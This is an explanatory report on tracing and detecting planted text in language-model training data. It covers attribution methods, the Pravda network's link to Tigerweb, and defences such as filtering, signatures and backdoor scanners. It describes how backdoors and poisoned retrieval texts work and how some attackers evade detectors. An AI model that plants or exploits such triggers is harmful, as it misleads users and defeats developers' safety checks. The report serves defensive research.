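The models in *WISE* are tiny by current standards, with at most 125 million parameters. Larger models encode far more information about the world, which matters because recognizing that a satirical article is absurd requires knowing what is normal.

Gupta and colleagues asked six models to explain satirical news. They used 500 articles from The Onion and 500 from the Betoota Advocate, its Australian counterpart, and had another model score each explanation from 1 to 5. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did badly. With a simple prompt, their explanations of the Australian articles averaged between 2.0 and 2.8 and often described the invented people and events as real. Two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 4.9 or more on a sample of 100 Australian articles.

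So a strong model can usually explain a joke once it knows there is one. Every article in this study was satirical and the models had to say why, which is easier than finding satire among sincere and deceptive pages. Three human judges who checked a sample of one small model's answers also often disagreed about how good the explanations were. The difference between 2 and nearly 5 is too large to be explained by inconsistent scoring, but the study does not show how often GPT-5.6 would mistake manipulation for satire or the reverse.

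Sometimes a text is both satire and manipulation. In *Deceptive Humor*, Reddy, Biradar and Saumya (2025) study jokes that contain a false claim. One example is a joke that Chinese products never last, except for COVID. A listener who laughs has to accept for a moment that China manufactured the virus. The joke may spread that idea more easily than a plain assertion would, and the writer can always say it was only a joke.

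Reddy and colleagues had ChatGPT write 9,000 comments of this kind in five languages and trained models to grade how obvious the satire was on a three-point scale. The best model chose the right grade for 44% of the English comments, compared with 33% for random guessing. Human and machine labels also often disagreed, so the grades themselves are part of the difficulty. Current models might do better, but they would still be grading only how obvious a joke is, which skilled propagandists and comedians can both control.

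There seems to be no published test of whether current large models can separate satire from manipulation in posts whose authors' aims are independently known. A fair test would give the model the context a person would use. Given the forum's name and a few of its other posts, a strong model would very likely identify the rabies story as a joke, and might also identify models like itself as the target.

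However, search companies don't always use the strongest model available. Dellinger lists five models behind DuckDuckGo's AI features, most of them small, cheap versions such as GPT-5.4 nano and Claude 4.5 Haiku. Answers shown beside millions of free searches have to cost very little, but checking where a strange story came from takes extra searches and a more capable model.

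## Can a model's behaviour be traced to a document and its author?

Holding a contaminator responsible for a chatbot's answer requires two investigations. Data attribution estimates which training documents caused the answer, and actor attribution establishes which person, group or state is behind a document. One can succeed where the other fails. For example, reporters soon found the source of Google's advice to put glue on pizza, but could identify its author only by a Reddit username. Investigators have named the company behind the Pravda network's sites and the man who runs that company, but nobody has traced anything a model learned to one of the network's pages.

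### Searching for the same words

The simplest way to look for a source is to search the training data for the words of the model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for three open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The tool searches everything the models trained on, which for the largest is about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

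The tool first finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, keeping only the longest version of each. It estimates how rare each stretch is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. It then keeps the rarest, about one for every twenty tokens of the answer, which removes common phrases like "on the other hand". Finally, it fetches up to ten documents for each remaining stretch and ranks them by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer.

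Reading trillions of tokens for every answer would take far too long, so the team prepared an index that lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows it. Finding a phrase then takes a few dozen comparisons, like looking up a word in a dictionary. Tracing an average answer of 458 tokens took about 4.5 seconds on a server with 40 terabytes of fast storage.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the model's output. In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool found the same words in the training data. This fact appears on many pages, and the model would presumably have produced it even if any one of them had been missing. When a phrase appears in more than ten documents, the tool shows a random ten, so blaming the author of any document it shows would be arbitrary.

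The search also misses text that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens but fell far behind another method on those longer than fifteen, because each new name broke up the matching passage. If a chatbot praised Tolvane's secateurs in its own words, the search would find little to match. A backdoor should be easier to trace once somebody knows the trigger, since an unusual phrase may appear in few documents besides the planted ones.

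Most commercial developers keep their training data private, but outsiders can check a document they already suspect with a text-completion test, like the one DFRLab ran on an article from RT. The test costs little to run. The best evidence comes from details a model could hardly guess. For example, when DFRLab gave Llama the name of a company from a press release, the model reliably supplied the company's phone number. But investigators can't use the test to find a source that nobody suspects. A positive result also shows only that the model trained on the text, which may have had nothing to do with the answer under investigation.

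### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how an answer would have changed if one document had been missing from the training data, without training the model again. The standard formula is:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training document and z′ is the answer. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text. The gradient, ∇L, lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. A large positive score means that the document changed the weights in a way that made the answer more likely, and a score near zero means that it made little difference.

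Suppose a model had only two weights, and the gradients were (2, 1) for the answer and (3, −1) for the document. If the loss curved equally in both directions, with H equal to 1, the score would be 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. If the loss curved five times as sharply in the first direction, the same gradient would move the first weight only a fifth as far, and the score would be 6/5 − 1 = 0.2. In that case, an investigator who ignored the curvature would calculate a score 25 times too high and overestimate the document's influence.

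The full Hessian for a model with 7 billion weights would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ended where the loss could fall no further, which is rarely true of language models.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether three such approximations find the right text. They trained pairs of small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, removing from one model's data the sentences that supported particular facts, such as where a person was born. For facts that only the model trained on the full data had learned, they checked whether the sentences with the highest influence scores mentioned both halves of the fact.

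At best, 26% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained both halves of the fact when the model had trained on Wikipedia, and 35% did when it had trained on a collection of openly licensed texts. Most of the others mentioned only one half, such as the city but not the person. The methods did better on grammar, where up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the construction in question. The task was easier than a real investigation because the team searched a sample of about five million sentences instead of the whole training collection.

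Results on larger models are not much better. Sindlinger and colleagues cite 2025 work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential for only 30% to 55% of questions. In another 2025 study they cite, an ordinary keyword search was more reliable than an influence method at finding documents that state a fact.

Their experiment also raises a problem that better approximations would not solve, which is that many of a model's answers may not depend on any one document or even a small group of documents. By their figures, the full Wikipedia model correctly produced roughly 660 of the facts that its training data supported, and the model trained without the supporting sentences still produced about 400 of these. It may have inferred some of them from related facts or general patterns, such as which countries particular surnames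 come from.

Planted text may be easier to trace than other training data because it teaches a model something the rest does not. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method that traces gradients through a model's internal representations of text. Researchers tested it by planting a backdoor in 5% of a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples. Given a prompt that set off the backdoor, the method found the planted examples with nearly 100% precision. Methods based on weight gradients did poorly because the planted and clean examples were so alike.

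Pretraining data is much harder to search. If 250 planted documents were hidden among 3.2 billion, a method that wrongly flagged one innocent document in a million would produce about 3,200 false positives. No published test seems to have recovered planted documents from a pretraining collection of that size by their influence.

### Training the model again

The most convincing test is to retrain the model without the suspected documents and see whether the behaviour disappears. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B that worked about 81% of the time. When they removed only the planted examples and retrained the model, the backdoor worked 5% of the time and the model's accuracy hardly changed. Removing clean examples, or harmless ones that contained the trigger, made no difference. But the researchers had planted the examples themselves,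 so they knew which ones to remove.

An investigator who has only a list of suspect documents from an influence method may get a weaker result. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting the data. A single document's effect can also be smaller than the chance differences between two training runs on the same data, so the investigator may have to remove a group of documents or repeat training several times.

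Checking influence scores by retraining takes a lot of computing even at a small scale. For *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used about 5,700 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on these checks. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, that study used no more than about 100 million tokens of text. Olmo 3 trained on up to 59,000 times as many. A developer might retrain a commercial model to remove a serious danger, but is unlikely to do so to settle a dispute over who caused one answer.

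Because the methods that need less computation give conflicting results, they can also mislead people who want somebody to blame. Sindlinger and colleagues warn of "unwarranted blame", and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) points out that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. Anyone who bases an accusation on influence scores should therefore at least report which methods they tried and the results of each.

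### When the model reads pages while answering

Tracing is much easier when a model retrieves pages to answer a question, because the deployer can log the pages it read. There are usually only a few, and the deployer can ask the question again without the suspicious page to see whether the answer changes. This is the same test as retraining the model without a suspicious document, but it takes seconds. The log should include a copy of the text, since the author may later change or delete the page. An outsider usually sees only the links shown with an answer, which may not include every page the model read.

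*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGOrigin, a system for finding the texts responsible for a wrong answer when a chatbot draws on a large database. A user reports the question and the wrong answer. RAGOrigin ranks the texts in the database by their similarity to the question and gives them to the model five at a time, repeating the question with each batch. It stops when half of the batches have failed to produce the wrong answer, which usually leaves a few dozen texts to examine.

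RAGOrigin then scores each text on its similarity to the question, on how well a language model can predict the question from it, and on how well the model can predict the wrong answer from it. It puts the three scores on a common scale, averages them, divides the texts into two groups and treats the higher-scoring group as suspect.

The team tested the system on seven datasets and fifteen kinds of attack. In the main tests, it flagged at most 3% of innocent texts and missed fewer than 1% of planted ones. The attacks succeeded 69% to 100% of the time before the team removed the flagged texts, and almost never afterwards. Each investigation took about two seconds and cost less than a tenth of a cent.

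An older method did much worse in the same tests. In "Poison Forensics" (2022), a team led by Shawn Shan, who later led the work on Nightshade, traced errors in image and malware classifiers by repeatedly grouping the training examples and discarding groups that had not contributed to the error. Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to retrieval by grouping texts by their wording, and on one dataset their version wrongly flagged 11% to 50% of innocent texts. The comparison is not quite fair, because their version no longer measured the texts' effect on a model, which was the main idea of the original.

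RAGOrigin's accuracy partly reflects the planted texts in these tests, which attackers had written to produce one particular wrong answer to one particular question. A page by a blogger who sincerely believed the same wrong answer might well score just as highly, so the system can identify the text that caused an answer without showing that anyone planted the text. It also always divides the texts into two groups, so it will flag some even if none were planted. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest first asking the model the question without any texts, to see whether it still makes the mistake. This check correctly identified 97% of the errors that poisoning had not caused.

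The system also depends on honest reports. Tolvane could report accurate praise of a rival's secateurs as a wrong answer, so that the deployer would trace the praise to honest reviews and delete them. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person check the results before anything is removed.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) describes TRACE, a system that looks for planted text before the chatbot answers, so nobody has to report a bad answer first. TRACE measures how strongly each token in the retrieved pages affects the model's probability of writing "Yes, the answer is:". It ignores punctuation, common words and words from the question. If the same word or phrase stands out on several pages, TRACE treats it as the answer and measures each token's influence again. It raises an alarm if the same tokens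 still recur across pages.

At a balanced setting, TRACE caught 88% of poisoned sets of pages and wrongly flagged 13% of clean ones. At a more sensitive setting, it also identified at least part of the attacker's intended answer in about 90% of cases on two datasets and over 70% on a third. But honest pages often agree with one another, which can also trigger false alarms. When the team chose 17 questions for which at least three genuine pages supported the right answer, TRACE raised a false alarm 39% of the time. If one question in a thousand drew poisoned pages, the balanced setting would produce about 150 false alarms for each poisoned set it caught. Chen and colleagues accept this and recommend TRACE only as a first screening before closer investigation.

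Some wrong answers can't be matched to any planted text, even when the model answers from retrieved documents. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), which tries to trace errors to particular characters on a page, separates answers that repeat a planted claim from refusals and from confused answers that say something else. How often each occurred depended more on the model and the question set than on the method of attack.

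### From a document to a person

Once investigators have a document, they look for traces left by the people who published it. Domain registration records show when somebody bought a site's name and through which company. They also used to show the buyer's name, but registrars have hidden most personal details since the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. The dates can still be useful, because dozens of similar names registered within minutes probably have one buyer.

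Sites on the same server don't necessarily have the same operator, because hosting companies rent space to many customers. CORRECTIV's *Hacks and propaganda* (2024) reports that a hosting business run by two Moldovan brothers served both a Russian disinformation campaign and pro-Russian hackers. Someone relying on shared hosting alone might have mistaken the two for one group.

Tracking codes are often better evidence. A service that counts a site's visitors gives each customer a code to put on their pages, so two sites with the same code probably report to the same account. In 2015 the researcher Lawrence Alexander found one such code on a group of pro-Kremlin websites and traced it to a man whose name appeared in a leaked staff list of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts. The leak made the connection much stronger, because the code alone could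 not have shown who employed him. But leaks are rare, and a forger can add a name to a genuine list.

Posting times can reveal working hours and therefore a likely time zone, unless software does the posting. Writing style can help identify an author when the texts are long and there are only a few candidates. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used the frequency of words such as "upon" to attribute twelve disputed Federalist Papers to James Madison rather than Alexander Hamilton. Style is much less useful for attributing a 37-word comment that anyone on the internet could have written, and a contaminator can have a chatbot rewrite the comment.

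Because each of these clues is fallible, investigators grade their conclusions. US intelligence agencies distinguish the probability that a judgement is true from confidence in the evidence behind it. In their guidance, "likely" means 55% to 80% and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. They rate confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on the quality of the sources. An analyst with one plausible but anonymous witness might say that a company is likely to be responsible, with low confidence. For influence campaigns, investigators can also use the Information Influence Attribution Framework, which classes evidence as technical, behavioural or contextual. Smith, Pamment and colleagues test it on real cases in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*.

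### How investigators linked Pravda to Tigerweb

The attribution of the Pravda network combined these clues. VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) started with one site aimed at France. Four others, aimed at Germany, Poland, Spain and English-speaking countries, had the same design, page code and external links, and all five ran from one address on a server in Russia.

VIGINUM then noticed that 41 sites aimed at Ukrainian towns used the same small browser icon as the Pravda sites. The 41 sites were on servers whose addresses began with the same numbers, so VIGINUM tried all 255 addresses in that range and found the French site at one of them. It concluded with "a high degree of confidence" that the two groups belonged to the same infrastructure. The addresses also led to 147 older sites for Russian and Ukrainian readers, some dating from 2013.

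None of this identified a person or company. In its second report, also from February 2024, VIGINUM found a link to both in archived copies of the older sites. Some copies from 2016 onwards had the logo of Tigerweb, a web developer in Crimea, at the bottom of the page, next to the Russian words for "development and technical support". Copies from 2014 had an email address belonging to Yevgeny Shevchenko, who later founded Tigerweb. The address of a page on Tigerweb's own website also contained the name of one of the Ukrainian news sites.

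These details are persuasive partly because they are old. Somebody trying to frame Tigerweb could put its logo on a new propaganda site, but is unlikely to have started in 2014, nine years before the Pravda sites appeared. The registration times also point to a single operator. Of the older sites, 25 were registered on one day in December 2013, less than three minutes apart, and another 30 within a few minutes in November 2018.

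Some of VIGINUM's other evidence is weaker. The French site's Telegram channel posted at every hour of the day, though less between one and six in the morning, which suggests automation but is little evidence of who set it up. The French articles contained mistakes typical of machine translation from Russian, such as calling the foreign minister Catherine Colonna "The Column". VIGINUM takes these mistakes as a sign that a Russian speaker was involved, but the network copies Russian articles, so anyone who machine-translated them would have produced similar mistakes.

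*Russia's so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (DFRLab, 2025) reports that forensic analysis of the websites by DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst later linked the network to Tigerweb and its owner, Shevchenko. Their analysis was not fully independent, because VIGINUM had already published its findings and they knew which company to look for. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* cautiously describes the sites as "related to" Tigerweb. The EU nonetheless included Shevchenko personally in its 2025 sanctions, as DFRLab reports.

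Tigerweb's part in the network is well established, but it is less clear who its client is, if it has one. Shevchenko worked in 2015 and 2016 for a technology company under the Russian-backed government of Crimea. VIGINUM found similarities with Inforos, a group of websites that the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence. Both networks created many sites in 2013, slowed down for several years and expanded again around the start of 2019. VIGINUM hypothesises that Tigerweb is a contractor for somebody else, but says it cannot formally confirm a link with Inforos.

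Tigerweb also did not write the articles its sites copy. If somebody traced a chatbot's false claim to a Pravda page, the author might be a reporter at TASS or the anonymous owner of a Telegram channel. Tigerweb would be responsible for putting the claim where crawlers could find it, but not for making it up.

### False flags, copies and anonymous authors

Planted evidence can also mislead investigators. In 2018 hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software containing clues that pointed to a North Korean group. The American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. Planting false clues is easier for a contaminator, who can copy a rival's tracking code in a few seconds. Tolvane's competitors could try to discredit it by posting clumsy praise for its secateurs from new accounts, so that people would suspect Tolvane of posting it.

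Innocent copying probably misleads investigators more often than deliberate framing does. Most of the Chinese state media text that Waight and colleagues found, for example, had apparently reached the training data through other people's sites. Deduplication can make this worse, because it may keep a blogger's recent copy and discard the original. An investigator searching the training data would then find the blogger and might never see the contaminator's original page.

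Anonymous authors are difficult to identify even when the source of the text is obvious. An investigator could identify the owner of a website that links to Poison Fountain without learning who wrote the faulty code. Reddit may hold an email address or login records for someone who posts on r/poisonai, but other members see only a username. Signed records of origin would help trace text from honest publishers, but an anonymous contaminator has no reason to provide them.

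### From an answer to a company

Suppose a gardener asks a chatbot with web search switched off about Harrick, a rival of Tolvane. The chatbot falsely says that Harrick's secateurs snap in frosty weather. The developer has published the model's training data, so Harrick hires an investigator to search it. She finds the claim in a forum post by an account that often praises Tolvane. The account's username matches one used elsewhere by Edwin Marsh, a freelance marketer whose website lists Tolvane as a client.

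These percentages are invented, but each is fairly generous for evidence of this kind. Each is the chance that a link holds if all the earlier ones do, so multiplying them gives the chance that all the links hold.

| Link | Chance that this link holds | Chance that the story is true so far |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned the claim from this post | 70% | 70% |
| The account's owner made up the claim and did not copy it | 80% | 56% |
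| The account belongs to Marsh | 75% | 42% |
| Marsh wrote the post for Tolvane | 70% | 29% |

Each of the four links is more likely true than not, but the story as a whole is probably false. To be 95% sure of the story, the investigator would have to be nearly 99% sure of each link.

The 29% applies only to this story. Tolvane might still be responsible if the account belonged to one of its employees rather than to Marsh, or if the model had learned the claim from another post that Tolvane paid for. The investigator would have to estimate those possibilities separately, and she would be wrong to treat every weakness in her story as evidence that Tolvane is innocent.

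Better evidence raises the final figure most when it supports the least certain links. If the chatbot had retrieved the post while answering, and the deployer's log and a repeated question made the first link 98% certain, the figure would rise to 41%. A leaked invoice from Marsh to Tolvane that listed the post would raise it more. If the invoice made it 95% certain that the last three links all held, the figure would be about 67%, even without a log.

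Nearly all the remaining doubt would then be about whether the post had influenced the model. Harrick could accuse Tolvane of paying for a lie about its products without resolving that doubt, since the lie was wrong whether or not a chatbot repeated it. To blame Tolvane for what the chatbot told the gardener, Harrick would still have to show that the model had learned the claim from Marsh's post.

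## Can developers detect planted text or verify where data came from?

By the time Harrick hires an investigator, a gardener has already read the lie about Harrick's secateurs. It would be better for the developer to keep Marsh's post out of the training data, or at least to notice the post's effect before releasing the model.

### Blocklists and duplicates

The simplest defence is to leave out sites that belong to a known campaign. DFRLab recommends that developers audit archives such as Common Crawl for these sites and remove their pages before training. Much of the work of identifying the Pravda network's material is already done, because CheckFirst maintains a dashboard of the network's articles with help from DFRLab. The audit matters most for small developers and those who release open models, because they tend to rely on public archives and are less likely to filter them rigorously.

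Developers can block a campaign's web addresses only after someone has exposed it. The Pravda network started in February 2023 and VIGINUM published its findings a year later, so a developer that collected data in between had no list of addresses to block. Blocking addresses also misses copies published elsewhere, which made up most of the Chinese state media text that Waight and colleagues found. A developer could instead search for the wording of the articles, as Waight's team did. But this would also match fact-checks that quote a false story at length to refute it, so removing every match would remove those fact-checks too.

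Deduplication can miss planted text even when a campaign repeats itself. When Graf and colleagues added a filter for duplicate documents to their test, it made no difference to how many planted comments survived. Each comment was under a different article, so the pages were not duplicates. Olmo 3's developers also removed repeated passages, but only those of at least 500 bytes, roughly twice the length of the average comment in the test. A lower limit would catch more comments, but it would also remove many proverbs, legal notices and famous quotations.

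### Treating comments separately

Quality filters, which score whole pages, can miss even an absurd comment. In tests by Graf and colleagues, a page with a comment that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 300 times the minimum for its topic.

Even a filter that scored each comment separately might still pass a well-written lie. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the kind of quality filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. Their version gave news sites with a poor record of accuracy much the same scores as sites with a good one.

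Graf's team proposes three changes to how developers prepare web pages, but has not tested any of them. One is to have the extraction program recognise comments and either delete them or filter them separately, for example by quality or age. This looks feasible because WordPress, the most common publishing software, runs on 85% of the pages where the team found comments. Deleting comments would also remove some useful text, such as a reader's note that a recipe gives the wrong oven temperature. It would make no sense on a forum, where users write everything, and it would not affect Tolvane's own website.

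Another proposal is to give less weight to pages where people can post without an account. By the team's counts, these are about 0.8% of crawled pages, so a developer would lose little. But this weighting would not have stopped the peptide sellers, who posted on Reddit, where people need an account to post.

The last proposal is to compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. A burst of praise for Tolvane under ten-year-old gardening articles would stand out. But honest readers also comment on old articles, so the developer would need another reason to discard new comments. Many pages also have no earlier copy to compare, since about a third of the addresses in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive had not appeared in any previous crawl.

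Waiting for editors to remove bad text can sometimes replace comparison. When Wikipedia editors undo an edit, they do so within five minutes about half the time and within a day 90% of the time. If Wikipedia held back each copy for a day and applied trusted editors' corrections before releasing it, the copy would contain about a fifth as much vandalism. A day's delay hardly matters to a developer that trains on the copy months later. The delay would help less with rarely read articles and with editions in languages that have few editors, and most of the web has no such editors.

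Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post and removing repetitive comments. They would do this mainly for their own readers and have little reason to do more for developers.

### Having a model rewrite the text

Some developers rewrite web pages with a language model to improve their data, which also disrupts some kinds of planted text. Graf and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase pages paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. They used 257 to 310 pages for each kind of planted text and checked what remained of it.

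| Planted text | What the team looked for afterwards | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| An instruction repeated after a trigger | The word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| An unsafe answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| An unsafe answer after a trigger | The substance of the answer | 70.0% |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

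Paraphrasing training data is meant to change the wording but keep the meaning, so it can destroy a backdoor's trigger and still leave most of the unsafe answers in the data. It may even make a marketer's claim more convincing by turning a clumsy comment into encyclopedic prose.

Rewriting might work worst on satire, because The Onion's advice on eating rocks would lose its tone in the style of Wikipedia, but the team did not test this. Rewriting also takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to run a language model over every page.

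### Screening smaller datasets

Filters can miss planted text even in post-training data, which is small enough for a developer to examine every example. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged whether each example was relevant, safe and respectful of privacy. Most versions of these filters found none of the poisoned examples. The examples were ordinary questions and answers on the right subject and contained nothing harmful, so the filters had little to detect. Draganov and colleagues found that filters can fail even when the defender knows exactly how the attack works, although audits of the finished model sometimes detected the attack.

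A more promising approach is to look for what many examples have in common. A single planted example rarely changes a model much, so a contaminator usually needs a group that pushes the model in the same direction. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for collections of captioned pictures that ranks examples by several signs of such a group and removes those on which the rankings agree. The filter can be used without knowing how much of the collection is poisoned. It suppressed a variety of attacks in tests of 19 configurations and kept considerably more clean data than some competing filters. But it also removes examples from collections that contain no poison, because clean examples share patterns too.

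Developers can also act during training. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that select the examples that seem most reliable as training proceeds, or limit the effect of the rest. These methods face much the same difficulty as a filter because they also depend on identifying which examples look wrong.

### What a hash or a signature can prove

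If developers can't recognise planted text by reading it, they might instead check where it came from. A hash shows only whether a file has changed since the hash was computed, and even a harmless change makes the check fail. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but a skilled attacker can defeat them. Neither kind of hash can detect text that was planted before the hash was computed.

A digital signature can link data to a named signer. Suppose Tolvane signs its article about secateurs. Its software computes a hash of the article and signs the hash with Tolvane's secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that Tolvane's key produced the signature and that the article has not changed since. A certificate identifies the key as Tolvane's, and the company that issued the certificate vouches for this.

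The best-known standard for signed records of this kind comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A C2PA record can also list the edits made to a file and the software used to make them.

Such a record would help against impersonation. The Russian operation Doppelgänger, for example, has published imitations of Le Monde and Der Spiegel. If those newspapers signed all their articles, a developer could tell that the imitations came from someone else.

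But the process doesn't check whether Tolvane's secateurs really outlast their rivals, or why Tolvane wrote the article, so the signature would be valid even if the article were false. TASS could sign its articles too. A signature may not even identify the writer, because a newspaper that automatically signed whole pages would also sign the comments underneath, including any that Tolvane had planted. Signatures let a developer choose which publishers to trust and hold them to what they published, but they don't help it judge which publishers are trustworthy.

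Little of the text on the web carries a signed record of its origin. C2PA developed mainly around pictures, video and audio, where the record can travel inside the file. Someone who copies a paragraph from a web page usually takes only the words, and the extraction programs that prepare training data discard almost everything else. Publishers have little reason to sign text as long as crawlers don't check signatures, and nobody is likely to go back and sign old forum posts. The encrypted connections that most websites use let a crawler confirm that it has reached the right site, but they provide no proof that can be stored with the copy for others to check.

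Documentation covers a dataset as a whole. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, proposes that the people who release a dataset answer standard questions about why they made it, what it contains, and how they collected and cleaned it. Croissant, a format from the industry group MLCommons, lets software read similar information and can include a hash for each file.

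Someone who downloads a fine-tuning dataset can use those hashes to check that nobody has tampered with it since its release, but not that its creator was honest. Asked who wrote the text in a web collection, a developer can truthfully answer only that millions of strangers did. The documentation can still help if investigators later expose a new campaign, because a developer with good records can find out which of its models trained on the campaign's pages.

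People also have to fill in the documentation correctly. Longpre and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets for the Data Provenance Initiative in 2023. A licence is one of the easier facts to record about a dataset, but they found that popular hosting sites often listed the wrong one, and listed none for more than 70% of the datasets.

### Scanning a model for backdoors

A developer can also examine the finished model, as can someone who downloaded it without seeing its training data. Most of this work concerns backdoors, with researchers looking for either the trigger or some trace of it inside the model.

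Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, relies on models memorising some of their training data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it gets the model to produce text, searches the text for recurring strings, and tests whether any of them affect the model's output and internal attention as a trigger would. Users don't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance, and the scanner only runs the model, which takes much less compute than training it. In one test on six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of them.

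The scanner depends on the model producing some of the planted text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of this on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Of 512 passages that the model produced without any prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not itself have triggered the backdoor. But this trigger was an obsessive way of writing about the subject, whereas Microsoft's scanner focuses on fixed phrases, so the result is better evidence about which kinds of trigger the scanner can find than about how well it finds fixed phrases.

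*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of finding triggers in roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It assumed the auditor has the model's weights and knows what kind of behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison. The simplest method worked best. It inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the model misbehaved. The trigger stood out in this ranking wherever the backdoor worked well.

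However, the team had added the real trigger to the list and knew where in the prompt to put it. The test therefore shows that a trigger is easy to recognise once someone tries it, but not that an auditor would find it. Trying 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts requires 3.6 million answers. If the trigger were a two-token phrase from the same list, there would be 576 million candidates, and the auditor would need about 86 billion answers.

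Three cleverer search methods, which adjust a string step by step until the model misbehaves, never found the planted trigger. Instead, they found general-purpose strings that get around a model's safeguards. Many of the backdoored models had become unusually easy to manipulate in this way, which would still give an auditor who noticed it a reason to look more closely.

Other scanners examine a model's weights directly. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes one that also tests the model's behaviour. Among 22 models, it labelled four of the five backdoored ones "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so it cleared none of them, and the label did not help users tell clean models from backdoored ones.

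The stronger label was never wrong, which is encouraging, but 17 clean models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. Even if the true rate were 16%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none. Tanveer also used these models while developing the scanner, so it may do less well on others.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that finds part of a backdoor's trigger without running the model. It ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the weights. In two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method found the trigger in none of 16 backdoors made by an attacker who knew about it and had prepared for it. That preparation requires control over how the model is trained, which someone who posts comments on websites doesn't have, so this failure matters mainly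 to people who download models from strangers.

Developers can also try to detect a backdoor when somebody uses its trigger. They can train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise when the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites tests on models that researchers had trained to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger. The probes, including some trained on general examples unrelated to the trigger, gave cases of imminent misbehaviour a higher score than ordinary cases more than 99% of the time. They might not work on a different family of models or against a backdoor designed to defeat them.

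Recognising a trigger is also easier than stopping its effect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports experiments on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when they encountered a trigger. Researchers separated the models' activity into features, some of which identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Changing those features did not necessarily change the language of the answer, but suppressing certain others could prevent the switch. The features that best detect a trigger may therefore not be the ones a developer needs to suppress to disable the backdoor.

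Almost all of this is of little use against the kind of influence that Tolvane or the Pravda network wants. *BackFlush* (2026) observes that existing detectors mostly assume a narrow, explicit trigger and do not extend well to misinformation. Many also require repeated fine-tuning or a long search. If a model has come to prefer Tolvane's secateurs, the only trigger to find is a question about secateurs.

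### Testing on suspected subjects

To detect that kind of influence, a developer can switch off web search and ask the model about subjects that somebody might have wanted to distort. This takes little effort, and a developer can repeat it for every new model. It works best for specific false claims, such as a report of a telephone call that never took place.

A shifted preference is much harder to recognise, because nobody knows what the model would have preferred otherwise. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, a clean model with 150 million parameters chose the promoted brand or company 55.1% of the time after post-training. The largest model trained on planted text chose it less often than that at all three doses. Only a comparison with a clean model of the same size revealed the effect. A commercial developer is unlikely to train an expensive model twice to make this comparison,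 and an earlier model would differ in too many other ways.

Developers say little publicly about how they deal with planted text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company cleaned and filtered data using several methods, including deduplication and classification, and conducts "due diligence" on its training data. The section on training data does not explain what the classifiers detect and does not mention poisoning.

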